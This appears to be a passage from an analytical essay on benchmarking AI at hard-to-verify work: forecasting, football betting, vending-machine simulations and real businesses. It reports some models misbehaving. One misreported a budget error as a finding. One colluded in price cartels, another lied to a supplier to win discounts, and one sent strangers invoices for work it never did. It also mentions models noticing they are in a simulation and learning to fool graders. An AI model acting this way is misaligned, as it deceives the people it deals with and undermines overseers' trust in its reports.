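The data therefore show shorter time horizons on real work, but they don't yet show slower growth. How much shorter the horizons are depends heavily on the success rate and on whose completion time is used to measure task length. ErnestScribbler's result that doubling times are steadier than time horizons doesn't help determine whether growth is slower on real work, because it comes from a fixed set of tasks measured over several years.

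### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work without trying to calculate a time horizon. In February 2026 its researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over parts of his job to AI, which failed every task. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger test from October. That test covers five kinds of work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and scores the results by the standards Epoch AI applies to employees.

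The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but a person would have had to revise or reject their work on every task. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse where they had to use judgment or pick up a style from examples. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's charts but produced a chart too crowded with information to read easily.

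Mistakes are easier to miss when feedback is unclear. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, for example, Astra set their token budget too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported this as a key finding about what the models could do. In ordinary programming, a mistake like that often causes a test to fail, but this experiment ran to the end and produced numbers with no sign that they were meaningless.

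The newer models in Hong's November test also all fell short of the employee standard. The test partly hides progress, because if Epoch AI removes each task that AI masters, models will always fail the ones that remain. It had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try and staff had begun to automate it.

AI went from failing every task in February to automating one routine task by October, which suggests fairly quick improvement, although the tasks and the scoring changed in between. Hong and colleagues also warn that a score of 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to doing the job, since the remaining requirements may be the hardest.

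### Why checkable work may improve fastest

The usual explanation for these results is that reinforcement learning works best on verifiable tasks. Every attempt needs a score, so models can get less training on tasks that are slow or hard to score.

Suppose learning a skill takes 100,000 attempts. If a program can mark each one in a second, marking costs almost nothing. If an expert paid $100 an hour needs half an hour for each, marking costs $5 million. If each attempt is a choice of research direction that takes six months to prove right or wrong, no developer could run 100,000 of them. Self-play avoids this problem in games because the winner follows from the rules, but there is no comparable test of whether a research idea was good.

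Experts also make mistakes when grading. If they approve 30% of weak work, training rewards the model for it, and the model may learn to produce whatever fools them.

If this explanation is right, the software trend overstates progress elsewhere because developers train most on tasks that are easy to check, and evaluators mostly measure the same kind of task. Epoch AI gives the same reason for its caution about the 2024 acceleration. The results of METR's judgment tasks and the tests on Epoch AI's staff work also fit the explanation, because models did worse on the parts of both that were harder to check.

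OpenAI's internal results fit less well with the idea that AI does better on work that is easy to check. A program can measure how fast inference code runs and whether its output is correct, but agents succeeded at only a quarter of the complex tasks of this kind. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking on a training run, which often means noticing that something looks wrong. The inference tasks may have been longer or harder, but the results show that a task can be easy to check and still be hard for AI.

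The main reply to the verifiability argument is that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to other work. Breaking a problem into parts, noticing a contradiction and trying another approach are useful in philosophy as well as in programming. Models' improvement at designing evaluations supports this, since nobody can mark such designs automatically. The small Qwen model that got better at maths after practising poker against itself supports it too.

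Models rank similarly across benchmarks, but this is weak evidence that their skills transfer to work that only an expert can judge. Most of those benchmarks have answers that a program can mark, so a high correlation between them shows that skills transfer from one checkable task to another.

Early progress on hard-to-check work can also come entirely from better performance on the checkable parts, which is easy to mistake for transfer. Most research combines checkable parts, such as writing code, with parts that need judgment. Suppose a project succeeds only if both go well, and the chance of good judgment stays at 30%. If the chance of getting the code right rises from 20% to 90%, the chance of completing the project more than quadruples, from 6% to 27%. Further improvement in coding can raise it only to 30%, unless judgment improves too.

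Transfer and this kind of bottleneck therefore predict similar results until models have nearly mastered the checkable parts. After that, performance should keep improving if skills transfer, but plateau if there is a bottleneck. Evaluation design should be a good test over the next year, because the best models already write code well and their designs are close to METR's standard. If the designs stay borderline while software time horizons grow another tenfold, the bottleneck would be the better explanation.

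## Forecasting, betting and running a competing business

Running a business against rivals is the hardest kind of task to measure, because the rivals respond and the results come late. Forecasting also has late results but no rivals, and betting adds competition over who can predict best. AI systems have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters, a few months earlier than expected from the trend. But when five models bet on a season of football, each lost money on average. No test of competing businesses yet gives enough evidence to estimate how fast AI systems are improving at running them.

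### Forecasting without an opponent

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which asks AI systems and people for the probabilities of future events. Epoch AI points out that models can't have seen the answers in training, because nobody knows them when the systems submit their forecasts. A program generates some questions from data such as share prices and economic statistics. The others come from forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and are often about one-off events.

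Forecasters receive a Brier score, which is their average squared error. A 70% forecast has a squared error of 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. The institute adjusts the scores for question difficulty because the human experts and the latest models answered different questions.

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, they scored 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 0.101 (lower is better). Models were improving by about 0.016 a year. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* later reported a gap of 0.017. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024, had scored 0.117, and Grok 4.20 scored 0.102 a year later.

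A forecaster who is equally confident on every question, and right as often as they expect, would score p(1 − p), where p is their confidence. For such a forecaster, the year's progress is like going from 86% to 88% confidence, and the superforecasters' score is like having 91% confidence.

The Forecasting Research Institute extended the trend and expected AI to match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent news and combines forecasts from several models. It also ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from forecasting sites. In April, superforecasters still led the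 highest-scoring AI on those questions, 80.3 to 75.8 (higher is better), according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*.

The human forecasts all date from 2024, and the institute extrapolates from them to newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares AI with how humans performed at one point in time. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but the institute agrees that the extrapolation grows less reliable with time. The statistical test found no significant difference between Cassi AI and the superforecasters (p = 0.41), which doesn't show that they are equal. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* used a different measure and estimated that the best AIs were at about 31 in July, compared with 36 for top professionals, and about six months from parity.

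ForecastBench scores have improved by a roughly constant amount each year, so we can estimate a yearly rate of improvement from them, but not a doubling time. Lower scores are better, but they can't fall below zero, and some events are unpredictable, so the improvement has to slow down eventually, however good the models become.

It also tests only part of what makes delayed feedback hard. The delay is fairly short, since a system joins the main leaderboard 50 days after submitting its forecasts. Each question also stands alone, so a bad forecast doesn't make later questions harder, whereas a shopkeeper who buys too much stock in May has less money to spend in June.

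### Forecasts that the price already contains

Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and pays $1 if a football team wins. A forecaster gives the team a 60% chance, and forecasts like this are right on average. Six times in ten the contract makes 40 cents, and four times in ten it loses 60 cents:

0.6 × 40 − 0.4 × 60 = 0

Betting on a correct forecast earns nothing on average if the market price matches it, and any fee turns the bet into a loss. To make money, the forecaster has to know something that the price doesn't reflect. For example, if a contract that pays $1 costs 60 cents and the true chance is 65%, each contract earns 5 cents on average.

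Betting skill is therefore relative, like an Elo rating, because prices become more accurate as bettors do.

Bettors also have to decide how much to stake. The Kelly criterion, which John Kelly published in 1956, gives the share of a bettor's money that makes it grow fastest in the long run. For a contract with price c and true probability p, it is

f = (p − c) / (1 − c)

With a price of 60 cents and a 65% forecast, f is 12.5%. If the forecast is right, 100 such bets in a row typically increase the bettor's money by about 70%. If the price is right, they typically reduce it by about 42%, even though each bet breaks even on average, because a loss takes a larger share of the money than a win adds.

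An error of five percentage points in a forecast probability adds only 0.0025 to the Brier score, about as much as models improve in two months. But a bettor who makes that error on every bet can lose two-fifths of their money.

Even the best forecasters on ForecastBench don't clearly predict better than market prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous forum post, compared the scores of 527 entrants with those of the market prices they had received with the questions. At least 442 entrants did worse than the prices. None did reliably better after a correction for the number of tests, although Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came close. Matching superforecasters on these questions therefore doesn't mean that an AI could make money betting on them.

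### A season of football betting

*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) had five models bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season. On each of 120 matchdays, the agent sees the bookmakers' odds, can improve its prediction program, and must place at least one bet before receiving the results. A season takes 500 to 1,000 tool calls, and each model played it five times.

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
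|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Only 3 of the 25 runs made a profit, and 6 lost everything. All five models' probabilities for the bets they placed were less accurate than those implied by the odds. The bookmakers also had a margin of about 5%, so even a bettor whose probabilities matched the market's would have lost money.

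An agent could have beaten every model's average by barely betting. The rules allowed penny bets, and a penny on each of 120 matchdays would have risked only £1.20 of the £220 that agents started with. In one run, GPT-5.4 switched to penny bets after concluding that it had no advantage over the market.

Some of the losses came from poor execution. In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for the Kelly criterion, which would have passed a test, but never used it. It ended by accidentally staking 98% of its remaining money on one match. In 8 of the 25 runs, the model declared the season over while it was still going on.

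Two people tried the same task with a week each to prepare. One, with two years' experience of modelling football, made 5.1% from 39 bets. The other, an AI researcher new to betting, lost 4.3%. By the first person's own probabilities, a season of those bets had a 38% chance of losing money, so these results aren't strong evidence that people can beat the market either.

KellyBench has a human preparation time, so a time horizon can be calculated from it, but the result would mostly measure luck. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 made a profit in 2 of their 10 runs. If a profit counts as success on a 40-hour task, METR's curve with a slope of 0.6 gives a time horizon of about eight hours, which looks plausible beside these models' results on software. But somebody who picked 120 roughly even bets at random, staking 1% of their starting money on each, would finish in profit nearly three times in ten.

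Judging the strategies themselves avoids some of this problem. Grady and colleagues asked betting experts for a checklist of what a sophisticated strategy contains. Opus 4.6 scored 26.5% on it and the experienced human scored 73.1%. When Opus 4.6 was given the checklist in advance, it scored 55% and its average loss shrank to 0.7%. Three runs are too few to establish that its returns improved, but the model could clearly build a better strategy when told what to include.

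KellyBench uses historical odds, so models compete against a market that doesn't adapt to them. A large bet doesn't move the odds, and no bookmaker turns away a model that keeps winning. The benchmark covers only one generation of models, so it can't be used to estimate a growth rate.

### Vending machines at the same location

A business simulation can include rivals that respond. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) introduced a simulation in which an AI runs a vending machine, choosing and ordering stock and setting prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model failed in some runs, for example after it forgot an order or misread a delivery schedule.

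Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* describes the harder version that Petersson's company now uses. The AI starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make as much money as it can. Suppliers may overcharge or go out of business, and customers demand refunds. A conference slide reproduced in AI Engineer (2026) lists about 2,000 turns per run, compared with 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks on the slide.

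In Vending-Bench Arena, several AIs run vending machines at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but Andon Labs scores each one on its own bank balance. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports the latest results, averaged over six solo runs per model and four Arena games between the three.

| Model | Alone | In the Arena | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
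| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |

All three models earned less with rivals present. Part of the drop may come from sharing customers rather than from the rivals' strategies, and the balances don't show how much came from each.

Newer models have not always done better in the Arena. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 lost to GPT-5.5 and to its own predecessor, Opus 4.7, in May 2026. Customers in the Arena almost always buy the cheapest option, but Opus 4.8 charged far more than its rivals for a Coke and kept the price high after sales had stopped. In solo runs, it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 did. In June, Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 finished behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 over five games (Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*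 (2026)).

Opus 4.8 earned less in solo runs at its highest reasoning setting than at the one below. Andon Labs suspects that the extra reasoning filled the model's memory sooner, so it condensed its notes more often and lost more information. On hacking tasks, by contrast, larger token budgets greatly lengthened time horizons.

In July, according to the Japanese site TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol won with about $7,400, ahead of Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 with about $3,200. GPT-6 Sol's winning balance in September was 42% higher, but the increase doesn't measure growth in competitive skill, because the rivals and their willingness to fix prices had also changed. A price cartel can raise every player's balance without anyone competing better. Opus 5 proposed or joined one in all six of its Arena games, while none of September's three models colluded.

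### How many runs a comparison needs

Balances and betting returns vary so much between runs that a few runs can easily rank two models in the wrong order. A standard rule of thumb gives the number of runs each model needs:

n ≈ 16 × (σ/δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and δ is the true difference between the models. With n runs per model, there is an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if the models don't differ. When n is very small, it is safer to add one or two runs.

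For KellyBench, the gap between the best and worst of five runs implies a standard deviation of about 29 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. Andon Labs gives a plus-or-minus figure for each solo average, such as $1,338 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The lower counts in the table apply if these figures are standard deviations, and the higher counts apply if they are standard errors. The Arena rows are based on the assumption that balances vary as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's did in solo runs.

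| Comparison | Difference | Runs needed | Runs done |
|---|---|---|---|
| KellyBench: GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 | 82 points | 3 | 5 |
| KellyBench: GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58 points | 11 | 5 |
| KellyBench: GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 | 3 points | 1,200 | 5 |
| Solo vending: GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol | $5,895 | 3 to 5 | 5 |
| Solo vending: Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 | $245 | 770 to 3,900 | 5 |
| Arena: GPT-6 Sol and Opus 5.5 | $2,436 | 6 to 25 | 4 |
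| Arena: Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 | $164 | 1,100 to 5,300 | 4 |

Of these comparisons, only GPT-5.4's lead over Kimi K2.5 and GPT-6 Astra's improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol are based on enough runs, and none of the Arena comparisons are. GPT-6 Sol won three of its four Arena games, but if all three models were equally good, there would still be a one-in-three chance that one of them won at least three. GPT-6 Sol also had a clear lead in the solo runs, which makes luck a less likely explanation for its Arena wins.

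Every KellyBench run also uses the same season, so more runs can't average out that season's luck. If underdogs won unusually often that year, any strategy that favoured them would look good in all five runs. Suppose a bettor earns an average of 3% on each stake, and places 120 bets a season at roughly even odds, each with 1% of their starting money. They would make 3.6% in an average season, with a standard deviation of about 11 points from luck alone. Showing that the profit was real would take about 73 seasons, and KellyBench's historical data cover only 30.

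Betting also complicates the argument that AI improves fastest on verifiable tasks. A program can check a betting profit instantly, but a single season's profit is weak evidence of whether the strategy was good, so training on it would often reward luck.

The Arena would be much cheaper to fix. If each game cost as much as a solo run, 25 games would cost about $2,600 for GPT-6 Sol and $12,000 for Opus 5.5. If Andon Labs also kept the same two rivals in every round, each new model's balance could be compared with the previous model's.

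For the solo version, Andon Labs fits a straight line through the record balances, which have risen by $822 a month. The fit is very close (R² = 0.95), but it uses only record-setting models, and a record can't fall. It leaves out models that didn't set a record, such as Claude Fable 5.1, which earned $5,422, about a third as much as GPT-6 Astra, though it scores only two points lower on Epoch AI's index of general ability.

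A straight line also means that each doubling takes longer than the last. At $822 a month, doubling a balance of $5,000 takes six months, and doubling GPT-6 Astra's $15,515 takes 19 months. This doesn't necessarily mean that ability is growing more slowly, since one vending machine can sell only a limited number of drinks.

### Whether the rivals behave like real ones

The Arena's rivals adapt during a game. They can undercut a price, answer an email or threaten a price war, so the Arena tests competition better than KellyBench, where the odds are fixed. But the rivals are copies of a few models, and they start each game with no memory of earlier ones. Real shopkeepers remember past price wars, and new competitors can enter the market.

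The simulation probably also makes dishonesty too profitable. After one supplier refused to give Opus 5.5 discounts, it told another supplier that it was already getting those lower prices, and the second supplier matched them. Real suppliers talk to each other and can stop dealing with a customer who lies. Some models also mention in their reasoning that they are in a simulation, and they might behave differently if they thought the customers were real.

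Tests with real customers have gone badly so far. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven models each had $300 and a computer, and none earned anything in 72 hours. One of them, Qwen 3.8, sent strangers $12,431 in invoices for work it hadn't done. Bottleneck Labs cancelled the invoices.

Andon Labs ran a larger test that ended in December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. The results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* show that all 15 lost money:

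| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first without selling anything, because it spent the least. Fable 5.2 found nearly all the customers and came second. When every active strategy loses money, a ranking by profit favors models that do very little, as with the penny bets in KellyBench.

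These results are weak evidence about AI's business ability, since few people could start a company and make a profit within 77 hours. They are even weaker evidence about competition, because the 15 businesses made 12 sales between them and were probably too small for any rival to notice.
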